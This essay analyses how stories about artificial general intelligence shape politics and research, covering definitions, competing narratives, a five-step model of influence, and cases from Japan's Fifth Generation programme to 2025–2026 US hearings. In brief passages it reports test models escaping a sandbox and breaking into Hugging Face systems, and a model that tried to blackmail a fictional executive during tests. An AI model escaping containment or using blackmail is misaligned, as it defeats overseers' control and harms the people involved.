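# How Expectations of Artificial General Intelligence Influence Politics and Research, and How to Measure It

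## What AGI narratives are and how they could influence a decision

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all mental work at least as well as people. Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of it or a test for it. An AGI narrative is a story about when AGI will arrive, who will build it, what it will do, and what people should therefore do now. Governments hear such stories from company heads, scientists, campaigners and their own advisers, and AGI now appears in legislation. A US defence act that became law in December 2025 sets up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The committee will examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), and must report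 to Congress by 31 January 2027. The clause alone does not show whether anyone's forecast led Congress to include it, whose forecast that was, or whether Congress would have set up a similar committee without one.

### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 when writing about international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, as quoted by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001 and gave it to Ben Goertzel as a book title.

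Later definitions of AGI use different standards. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, added that the systems must generate around $100 billion or more for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which relays reporting by The Information. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on psychology. It takes the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult as its standard and scores models on ten abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford judged AGI by breadth alone and said it had already arrived, because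 language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

Whether a model counts as AGI can therefore depend on the definition used. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) took this remark as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, also said that month that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI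 Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. According to *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser), AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others.

This looseness matters in politics because people can agree on a sentence about AGI and mean different things by it. A legislator who votes to prepare for AGI may have in mind a machine that replaces office workers, a weapon, or a conscious being. A company can call AGI close when it wants investment and distant when a rule or contract would constrain the company. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) places AGI among what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, where each side knows that the others use the word differently and exploits the disagreement. On that view, more evidence about what the machines can do will not end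 the argument. The dispute over Astra is consistent with this.

### The main narratives

In the abundance story, AGI ends scarcity and most disease. Its best-known proponents are heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each told it in an essay published in the autumn of 2024, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two. Altman writes that reaching an "Intelligence Age" will take computing power, energy and human will. Amodei forecasts the elimination of most cancer, a doubled human lifespan, and 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. Proponents of this story mostly want governments to help with building and to give companies room to develop AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the second request most bluntly in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost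 lives".

Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Each author says he is not a prophet and then prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits risks without narrowing his forecast, and makes his company look necessary without mentioning its commercial interest. Barkett reads the essays closely, but the interpretation is strained at points. Amodei wrote that AI would speed up an existing drift towards democracy, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which fits poorly with the charge that he treats the outcome as settled.

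People who tell the catastrophe story expect AGI, or a superintelligence that far exceeds people across mental tasks, to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that calls for an international "off switch" for such systems, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Some people tell both this story and the abundance story. Altman, for example, warned US senators about the dangers of AGI in May 2023.

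In the race story, whoever gets to AGI first will dominate, so one's own country must get there before a rival such as China or America. Officials, defence analysts and companies that want public support tell this story, and they ask for money, fast construction and light rules. Writers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank with military clients, have compared AGI with nuclear technology. A US executive order of January 2025 says the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". Those words refer to AI in general, and a government can compete for leadership in AI without believing in AGI.

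Critics of the industry hold that AGI is a myth that companies spread to attract money and avoid regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, described AGI in 2024 as "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". These critics want governments to discount the companies' forecasts and regulate existing systems. Some add that talk of AGI distracts from present harms. This view is also a narrative about the future that comes with a policy demand, and claims about its influence need the same kind of evidence as claims about the other narratives.

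In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three camps through one manifesto-style text each, chosen from prominent voices that publish statements of principle. For the existential-risk camp, which warns of human extinction, they chose MIRI's *The Problem* because they regard MIRI as the largest and most established group in that camp. For the accelerationists, who have few formal organisations, they chose Andreessen's manifesto. For the critical scholars, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which puts the needs of marginalised communities first. They examine what future each author wants, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much room people have to change course. The texts differ widely on the first three questions. On the last, they judge all three texts deterministic, since each presents a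 future that is fixed unless the world adopts the author's remedy.

That last finding depends on a broad use of "deterministic". A warning that disaster will follow unless governments act is a conditional forecast, and it presupposes that governments can act. DAIR's text rejects inevitability outright, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. Three hand-picked texts also cannot show how common a view is. Oldenburg and Papyshev go on to find similar assumptions in the laws and strategies of several governments, but they say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other channel. A resemblance between a manifesto and a law is a reason to investigate a link, which they leave to later studies.

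### How expectations act on the present

Sociologists have studied promises about technology for more than twenty years, in a field called the sociology of expectations. Its central idea is a loop in which a laboratory promises a technology, the promise attracts money, staff and standing, and these help the laboratory keep its promise. These resources also make the promise harder to drop, because backers want a return and employees have staked their careers on it. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and described a "lock-in" of this kind. OpenAI's funding shows how large such a loop can get. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with the company in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, with AGI research as a stated purpose. But ChatGPT had become a very popular product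 in the meantime, so investors were not relying on a promise alone.

The sociologist Jens Beckert offers one explanation for why careful people act on forecasts they cannot check. He argues that when nobody can calculate the odds, decision-makers still have to choose, and they do so by treating one imagined future as if it were true. Beckert calls these imagined futures "fictional expectations", though they are not necessarily false. A restaurant's business plan, for example, is fictional in this sense until the restaurant opens.

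A sociotechnical imaginary is larger and develops more slowly. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, coined the term and defines it as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", reached through science and technology. She and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept to compare countries, with South Korea's plans for nuclear power as one example. The future has to be desirable, so the catastrophe story fits only through the safe world its tellers hope for. Institutions also have to uphold the vision, which a chief executive's essay cannot achieve by itself. Barkett acknowledges this by calling the essays attempts to project an imaginary, and adds that reading texts cannot establish whether audiences believed them.

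Forecasts can also change their own chances of coming true. If enough engineers believe that AGI is five years away and join the companies building it, AGI may arrive sooner than it otherwise would, making the forecast self-fulfilling. A warning of disaster can be self-defeating if it leads governments to take precautions that prevent the disaster. Anyone who later counts that warning as a mistake overlooks its role in preventing the disaster.

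*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) builds several of these ideas into an account of AGI. In ordinary hype, expectations rise, the product soon disappoints and attention moves on. "Deep hype" rests on a promise to change civilisation at some undefined date, so hardly anyone can check it in the present and there is no deadline for it to miss. The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and what it is worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness about these questions lets promoters revise a promise without breaking it, and investors who make their money from speculation have reason to keep investing.

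The account explains well how belief in AGI could outlast a run of missed dates. It is much weaker as evidence that the belief is mistaken, because Belsunces Gonçalves assumes from the start that AGI is not technically feasible. Several of the forecasts quoted in the paper also include dates, so anyone who fixes a definition of AGI can check them. In 2011 Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026 or much later, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has named 2030. The paper also places the Future of Life Institute's letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, while dating it to March of the same year. The letter came first, which matters because the paper's argument is about what caused what.

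The word "hype" poses a related problem. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, defines hype as a social dynamic that stages and circulates an "exaggerated and implausible" prospect. A writer who uses the word in that sense has judged the promise unfounded before asking whether it influenced anyone.

### The steps from a story to a decision

None of these theories says how to tell, in a given case, whether a story made a difference. For that it helps to split influence into five steps. Suppose that a consultancy publishes a report forecasting AGI by 2029 and warning that countries without large data centres will fall behind. Eight months later the energy minister of a medium-sized country signs a state loan guarantee for a data centre. (Minister, report and country are invented.)

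1. Exposure: an aide summarises the report for the minister. Mailing lists, meeting diaries and citations in briefing papers can establish this much.
2. Attention: she puts AI on the agenda of a cabinet committee that has never discussed it. Agendas and minutes record the change.
3. Belief: she comes to think that AGI by 2029 is likely. This is the hardest step to observe, and a confidential interview or survey is usually the best evidence on offer.
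4. Public speech: she tells parliament that the country has three years to get ready. The transcript proves that she said it.
5. Decision: she signs the guarantee. The document is public, but what she would have signed without the report is not on record anywhere.

Each step needs its own evidence, because one can happen without the others. The minister may talk about AGI because the idea appeals to her party. She may think the forecast is absurd but sign because the region needs jobs, or she may believe the forecast and do nothing. The decision can also come first, with an aide finding the report afterwards to justify it. Much of the literature leaves out these possibilities. For example, *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that common stories about AI shape decisions and "will eventually unfold concrete material consequences", which goes straight from the story to the last step.

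### Rival explanations

Even if there is a complete trail from the report to the signature, something else may have caused the minister's decision, such as a real advance in AI. She might have watched a new model do in an afternoon what her analysts do in a week, which would have given her reason both to take the report seriously and to want a data centre. Researchers call such a common cause a confounder.

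By December 2026 this explanation is strong, because what AI systems do can itself lead people to believe in AGI. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the aim and rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model generated the proof and that it then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, and the makers of ARC-AGI-3 caution that a top score on their test does not prove AGI. Goertzel,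 who uses Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A reasonable official could conclude from this evidence that AGI has arrived, that it is close, or that something essential is still missing.

Incidents can work in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fried reports that people expressed more worry about the pace of AI afterwards. A lawmaker who began to speak about loss of control that August might have been persuaded by a forecast or by news of the incident.

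Self-interest is a different kind of rival explanation. If the invented data centre is in a marginal constituency, or its builder gives money to the minister's party, she has a motive that doesn't depend on any forecast, and the narrative is at most a respectable reason to give in public. Interest also affects what people who promote the narrative say. Barkett grants that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and that talk of humanity's welfare helps it with regulators, though the paper holds that this explanation is incomplete. The other possibility to exclude, often the easiest to check, is that the plans already existed. If the ministry drafted the guarantee two years earlier, for ordinary cloud computing, the report cannot have caused it. The report may still have increased the sum or sped up the signing, and an honest estimate of its influence would count only that difference.

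### Influential, unfounded and false

Whether a story influenced a decision, whether its tellers had good grounds at the time, and whether it came true are separate questions. A forecast with no basis can change a budget, a careful one can go unread or turn out wrong through bad luck, and a guess can turn out right. For example, Amodei said in 2024 that AGI might come as early as 2026. To find out whether this remark influenced anyone, a researcher would have to follow particular readers through the five steps. Whether he had good grounds for it depends only on what was known in 2024. Whether it came true depends on the definition of AGI. By Brockman's personal judgement it had come true with almost four months of 2026 left, but by Goertzel's it had not.

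Claims that AGI is not close should be treated as AGI narratives too. In May 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told the US Senate that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence". A senator who treated AGI as less urgent after hearing this would also have been acting on an expectation.

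## National races: Japan's Fifth Generation programme and the US–China contest

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had helped guide the country's rise in electronics, invited foreign delegations to a conference in Tokyo. Japanese engineers described a "fifth generation" of computers that would work with knowledge rather than just data. They said that by the 1990s such machines would reason and understand speech and ordinary language. This promise was closely related to AGI, though nobody called it that, and officials in Washington and London used it to justify large programmes of their own. The Japanese programme ended more than thirty years ago, so historians can compare what its promoters promised with how other governments responded and what followed.

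### Japan's programme

The Fifth Generation programme ran from 1982 to 1992. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They worked on computers with many processors running in parallel, and on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives conclusions. MITI also wanted to show that Japan could originate technology and not just improve on other countries' inventions. It called the goal "knowledge information processing", a term that suggested AI but did not specify a level of performance.

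The engineers built parallel computers and software for them, and they advanced the theory of logic programming. Few customers wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations were improving quickly and cost much less. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone. The forecast that Japan would lead the world in intelligent computers had failed, but it had already helped to raise money abroad.

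### The US Strategic Computing Initiative

In December 1983 the US Congress approved the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to achieve machine intelligence within ten years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reconstructs, draft by draft, how the agency made the case for it. The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He believed that chip design, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that a decade of tight budgets had left good researchers short of work.

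In his draft of September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years and justified the request by competition with Japan. He estimated that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and he called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In his draft of May 1983, two months after President Reagan announced a missile defence programme, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the outside threat. DARPA published the plan that October as *Strategic Computing* (1983). Its executive summary justifies the programme by the needs of commanders facing larger forces and does not mention Japan. The plan sets out spending of $50 million, $95 million and $150 million in the fiscal years 1984 to 1986, and about $600 million over five years.

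The stated threat changed from draft to draft while the research stayed much the same, which suggests that Kahn wanted the research first and then looked for a threat to justify it. In Congress, though, Japan mattered a great deal. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning that Japan was about to dominate AI, and Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He reminded Cooper of what Japan had done to American car makers and recommended that DARPA spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

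Cooper and Kahn both came home from visits to Japan convinced that the Japanese were far behind in AI and heading down the wrong path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Roland and Shiman conclude that the Japanese threat did more than anything else to sell the programme to Congress, although it was the argument Kahn and Cooper believed least.

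Evidence this direct is rare. It includes dated drafts, a congressional staff member pressing for more money, and an official who says he promoted a forecast he did not believe. However, Cooper was retired and speaking with hindsight, and he may prefer to be seen as a shrewd salesman than as someone who misjudged a rival. His superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was sincerely worried about the Fifth Generation. Congress also had reasons for concern unrelated to any forecast, since Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. During Reagan's military build-up, it might well have paid for computer research without any story about thinking machines. The story most likely made the request urgent and protected its size.

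Over ten years DARPA spent an extra $1 billion but did not achieve machine intelligence. It cancelled a robot vehicle meant to scout across open country and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The most disappointing results came in computer vision and expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a problem, though these had seemed the most promising fields. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their goals, the navy got two useful planning systems, and research on parallel computers flourished under the new name of high-performance computing. Some say a logistics program called DART contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA spent on AI during the initiative. America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew over the decade, but Roland and Shiman also credit many other programmes and companies. Some of the initiative's own supporters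 thought Japan had chosen the wrong approach before America responded.

AI projects typically combined a grand aim with a practical product. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of AI's promises and funding, Galanos (2023) finds that backers mostly wanted industrial or military benefits and had little interest in artificial brains. Cooper understood that this was true of Congress, so he insisted that Kahn's plan name particular weapons and dates, and Congress funded it.

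### Britain's Alvey programme

A British mission of civil servants, academics and business people also attended the Tokyo conference. According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European government delegations there concluded mainly that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. The report describes ESPRIT, a European Commission research programme, and Britain's Alvey programme as responses to the Japanese one. Its title presents the project as a success, which is a reason for caution about its claims of influence abroad, but Keliher's critical study of Alvey, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987), which drew on interviews with sixty-one people, partly supports them. Keliher traces the Alvey programme to "Swindon and Tokyo", Swindon being the headquarters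 of the Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research.

In 1982 a committee under John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, proposed a five-year, £350 million programme covering microchips, software engineering, AI and how people interact with computers. In February 1983 the minister Kenneth Baker told the House of Commons that investment on this scale would determine the course of much of the industry's research, so the government had to make the right decisions (Hansard, 1983). The original proposal was for the state to pay 90% of the cost. Ministers bargained this down and agreed to provide £200 million, with £110 million from the Department of Industry, £50 million from the research council and £40 million from the Ministry of Defence.

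Margaret Thatcher's government had come to power opposed to this kind of spending. Sir Keith Joseph, a member of the cabinet that considered the proposal, had argued while in opposition that industrial winners do not need taxpayers' money and that losers waste it. But unemployment and complaints from manufacturers had already pushed ministers towards what they called "constructive intervention", which the press reported in October 1980, a year before the Tokyo conference. The government was already changing course when Japan gave it a reason to choose computing.

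The programme committed £150 million to 115 firms for 198 projects. The large defence and telecommunications companies had the expertise and held most of the power within it, and Keliher argues that they used the programme for their own short-term ends and left British industry in narrow niches. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* praises it for getting rival companies, universities and government to work together and for attracting leading scientists back to Britain. Both verdicts may be right, since Keliher's concerns the industry's competitiveness and the article's concerns habits of research. The outlook for competitiveness stayed poor, and in 1990 Fujitsu of Japan bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker. Although the thinking machines never came, British ministers had reason to worry about Japanese competition in ordinary computers.

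### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, the legal scholar Claire Boine argues that stories are "central drivers" of AI policy. Her first case is the contest between the United States and China. Her account of it starts with Go, an ancient Chinese board game with about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far too many for a computer to search one by one. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo, a program that combined neural networks with a search method. AlphaGo studied expert games and then improved by playing against itself millions of times. In March 2016, more than 200 million people watched it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his time, by four games to one.

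In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by a company whose services China blocked, beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, by three games to none in Wuzhen, China. Go was one of the four arts that Chinese scholars had to master. A leaked order forbade Chinese outlets to cover the match live. Two months later China's State Council issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it was not AGI by any common definition. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's Chinese business, nevertheless called its victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. According to Boine, Lee suggests that the matches influenced the plan's timing and ambition.

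Judging by the dates, Boine overstates the role of a game of Go when she writes, in her heading for this part of her essay, that it "set off" the race.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China's State Council includes AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" industrial policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year plan for AI |
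| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes a strategic plan for AI research |
| March 2017 | China's premier names AI in his yearly report to the legislature, and the science minister says that a national AI plan is in preparation |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie in Wuzhen |
| July 2017 | China's State Council issues the plan |

China was drafting the plan before Ke Jie played, so his defeat cannot have prompted it. The Seoul match is a more plausible cause, but AI was already on the State Council's list eight months before it. The matches may still have sped up the plan or made it more ambitious, as Lee more modestly suggests. He was well placed to hear what officials were saying, but he also invests in Chinese AI companies, and a story of national awakening made those companies look important. A historian would need the drafts from before and after each match to settle the question,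 and the Chinese government has not published them.

Other governments' AI strategies also gave China a reason to publish its own, regardless of who won at Go. Boine herself notes that Canada had released a national strategy in March 2017 and that many countries were doing the same. Chinese planners could also read the American strategy of October 2016.

Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the text concerns uses of AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts, city management and defence, and the targets are largely industrial, including a core AI industry worth one trillion yuan a year by 2030. General AI is one of many topics listed for basic research. Boine is right that the plan never mentions the United States, but it calls AI a new focus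 of international competition and says that the major developed countries treat the technology as a matter of national strategy and security. Chinese officials were thinking about rivalry before American commentators described a race.

### The Sputnik reading in Washington

American writers quickly took up Lee's comparison. In October 2018 *Wired* published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", by its editor Nicholas Thompson and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who cited Lee and linked AlphaGo to Chinese public investment. They also reported a leaked White House presentation about keeping China out of a new mobile network, to stop Beijing from "grabbing the commanding heights of the information domain". Boine thinks the phrase was borrowed directly from China's 2017 plan, which is possible, but "commanding heights" goes back to Lenin and has been a common expression in English for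 decades.

Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that year, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commissioners wrote in their final report of March 2021 that breakthroughs such as the Go victory had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. They acknowledged that the contest differed from the space race because the American and Chinese economies were closely linked. They also identified as a weakness that most of the advanced chips AI needs came from one company, TSMC, in Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese mainland.

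In Boine's account, their call for investment in American chip factories became reality in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a $280 billion package with $52 billion in chip subsidies. Boine also connects the same anxiety to a law authorising up to $2 billion a year in military grants for Taiwan from 2023 to 2027. But members of Congress had introduced a chip subsidy bill in June 2020, and Congress authorised the subsidy programme in a defence act that became law in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The 2022 act mainly added the money. The commission had sent Congress earlier recommendations, so it may still have helped. But a worldwide chip shortage had halted production at car factories in the meantime, states wanted the new plants, and the Pentagon had worried about foreign suppliers for years. The United States had also been arming Taiwan since long before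 AI chips became a concern.

It is harder to tell whether expectations of AGI influenced export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its published reasons were military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. ChatGPT came out the following month, so the AGI talk that followed its release cannot have influenced these rules. Some of the officials who wrote them may have held strong private views about where AI was heading, but the text of the rules would not show this.

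The idea of an AI race with China explains later chip policy poorly, because people have used it to argue for opposite decisions. Supporters of tight export controls say that America must deny China the computing power to catch up. Opponents say that America wins by making the world, including China, depend on American chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Knowing that Trump saw AI as a race with China would not have been enough to predict this decision. NVIDIA's lobbying and the revenue help explain it.

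Boine's best argument is that American measures against Chinese technology probably pushed China to develop its own, which then gave Americans further proof of a race. This is plausible, and Chinese leaders do cite the American controls when they call for self-reliance. But the controls strengthened an aim China already had. It set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014 and included semiconductors in its *Made in China 2025* industrial policy the following year.

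### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Until 2024, US officials mostly described the race as one over AI in general. In November of that year, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its first annual recommendation, asking Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to an AGI capability. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. They offered little evidence that China was running such a programme.

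Schmidt, whose commission had done much to spread the race story, opposed the idea. In March 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that China would try to stop America from building a machine that could secure permanent American dominance, probably through sabotage or worse. They took the forecast of superintelligence seriously but recommended the opposite policy from the commission's.

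The closest Congress is known to have come to adopting the commission's proposal is the defence act of December 2025, which provides for a Pentagon committee on AGI but gives it no project to run. In November 2025 Trump signed an order for a "Genesis Mission", which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a shared computing platform for using AI in science. It shares the proposal's comparison to the Manhattan Project but not its goal of acquiring AGI. No public record connects the order to the proposal, and American politicians have called for new Manhattan Projects on many subjects since the 1940s.

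### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing seven months after the commission's report. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how quickly AGI had joined the older language of the race. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by speaking of a "new Cold War" and the space race. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said its rogue machines were a form of AGI, which he described as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He claimed, without giving evidence, that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". He also said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to conform to human values and to the laws that apply to people.

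Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described two races to the committee. The first was the familiar struggle with China for commercial and military advantage. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. He therefore wanted America to compete hard, set up a classified programme to test the risk of losing control, and consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Beall also said that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised Americans that January, "absolutely is our Sputnik moment", a phrase Lee had used seven years earlier for China's reaction to a Western machine.

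Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that companies could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. He therefore argued for stronger export controls, federal testing of models, and 50 gigawatts of electrical power for the industry by 2027. Anthropic stood to gain from most of these measures, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors and it needs the electricity. He also described tests in which Anthropic's own model tried to blackmail a fictional executive. This was a surprising disclosure from someone with a commercial interest, though he added that America could manage such risks at home but not in China. His forecast has held up well, judging by GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics, whether or not they amount to the country of geniuses he described.

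Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Clark replied that the analogy was partly wrong because private companies, rather than the government, had built frontier AI. Torres then brought up a budget bill before Congress that would have all but repealed tax credits for clean energy, and asked whether it was wise to restrict the supply of power in the middle of an arms race.

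Other members did much the same. Krishnamoorthi used the race to argue against deporting foreign researchers and cutting science grants. Shontel Brown of Ohio used it to ask for apprenticeships, and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii used it to oppose cuts at two federal agencies that work on technical standards and cybersecurity. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said government should get out of innovators' way. Darin LaHood of Illinois asked whether a patchwork of state laws would slow America down, while Seth Moulton of Massachusetts wanted states to keep the power to regulate. These are familiar Democratic and Republican positions, and most of the members would surely have held them without the race, but it gave them a shared reason to offer for policies on which they disagreed.

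Only one of the bills, the AGI Safety Act, depends on AGI being possible, and it was still unfinished. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would make advanced chips report their location, in response to smuggling. Beall cited an estimate that 100,000 chips had reached China illegally in one year. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced that day, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models because of fears about data and propaganda.

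*Washington is waking up to AGI*, published that week in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, nevertheless described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". It quoted Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who told the witnesses that their evidence had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". His remark is some evidence of belief, or at least of alarm. But he then asked whether safety work would slow America down, which was not the response that people warning about superintelligence wanted. Transformer also noted that Congress seemed ready to block state AI laws for ten years. Clark had argued at the hearing that the short time left before powerful AI was a reason to keep state laws as an option. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. Governors and several Republican senators had been fighting the ban for their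 own reasons, so the result should not be credited to the hearing.

### "Whoever wins superintelligence wins"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was leading China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also repeated his opposition to what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Torres, a Democrat, had made nearly the same claim about superintelligence fifteen months earlier.

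The sentence may mean less than it appears to, because Trump told the assembly that he would use "superintelligence" as his word for AI, since "artificial" makes it sound fake. He began the remark with "whoever wins AI" and then changed the term. His use of the word in a speech to the world's governments does not show that he expects machines to far exceed people, or that any policy changed.

China's president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington on a state visit that week. Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, used the visit to call for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

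### China's own account

Official Chinese statements had warned of AI's risks years before Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, told the 2025 hearing he suspected that no parallel conversation about them was going on in China. The 2017 plan said that AI could disrupt employment, law, privacy and social stability, and called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. In April 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing general AI and also to guard against its risks. The Chinese term translated here as "general AI" can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, and American readers who are looking for a race tend to read it as AGI.

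Chinese policy has since continued to emphasise the use of AI. An "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across 70% of the areas it covers by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies pursue AGI, including DeepSeek, which names it as its goal. The Chinese state may also have unpublished plans. But on the public record, Krishnamoorthi's "all-out push" describes the ambition of certain companies better than it describes the government's programme, which is much closer to the first of Beall's two races than to the second.

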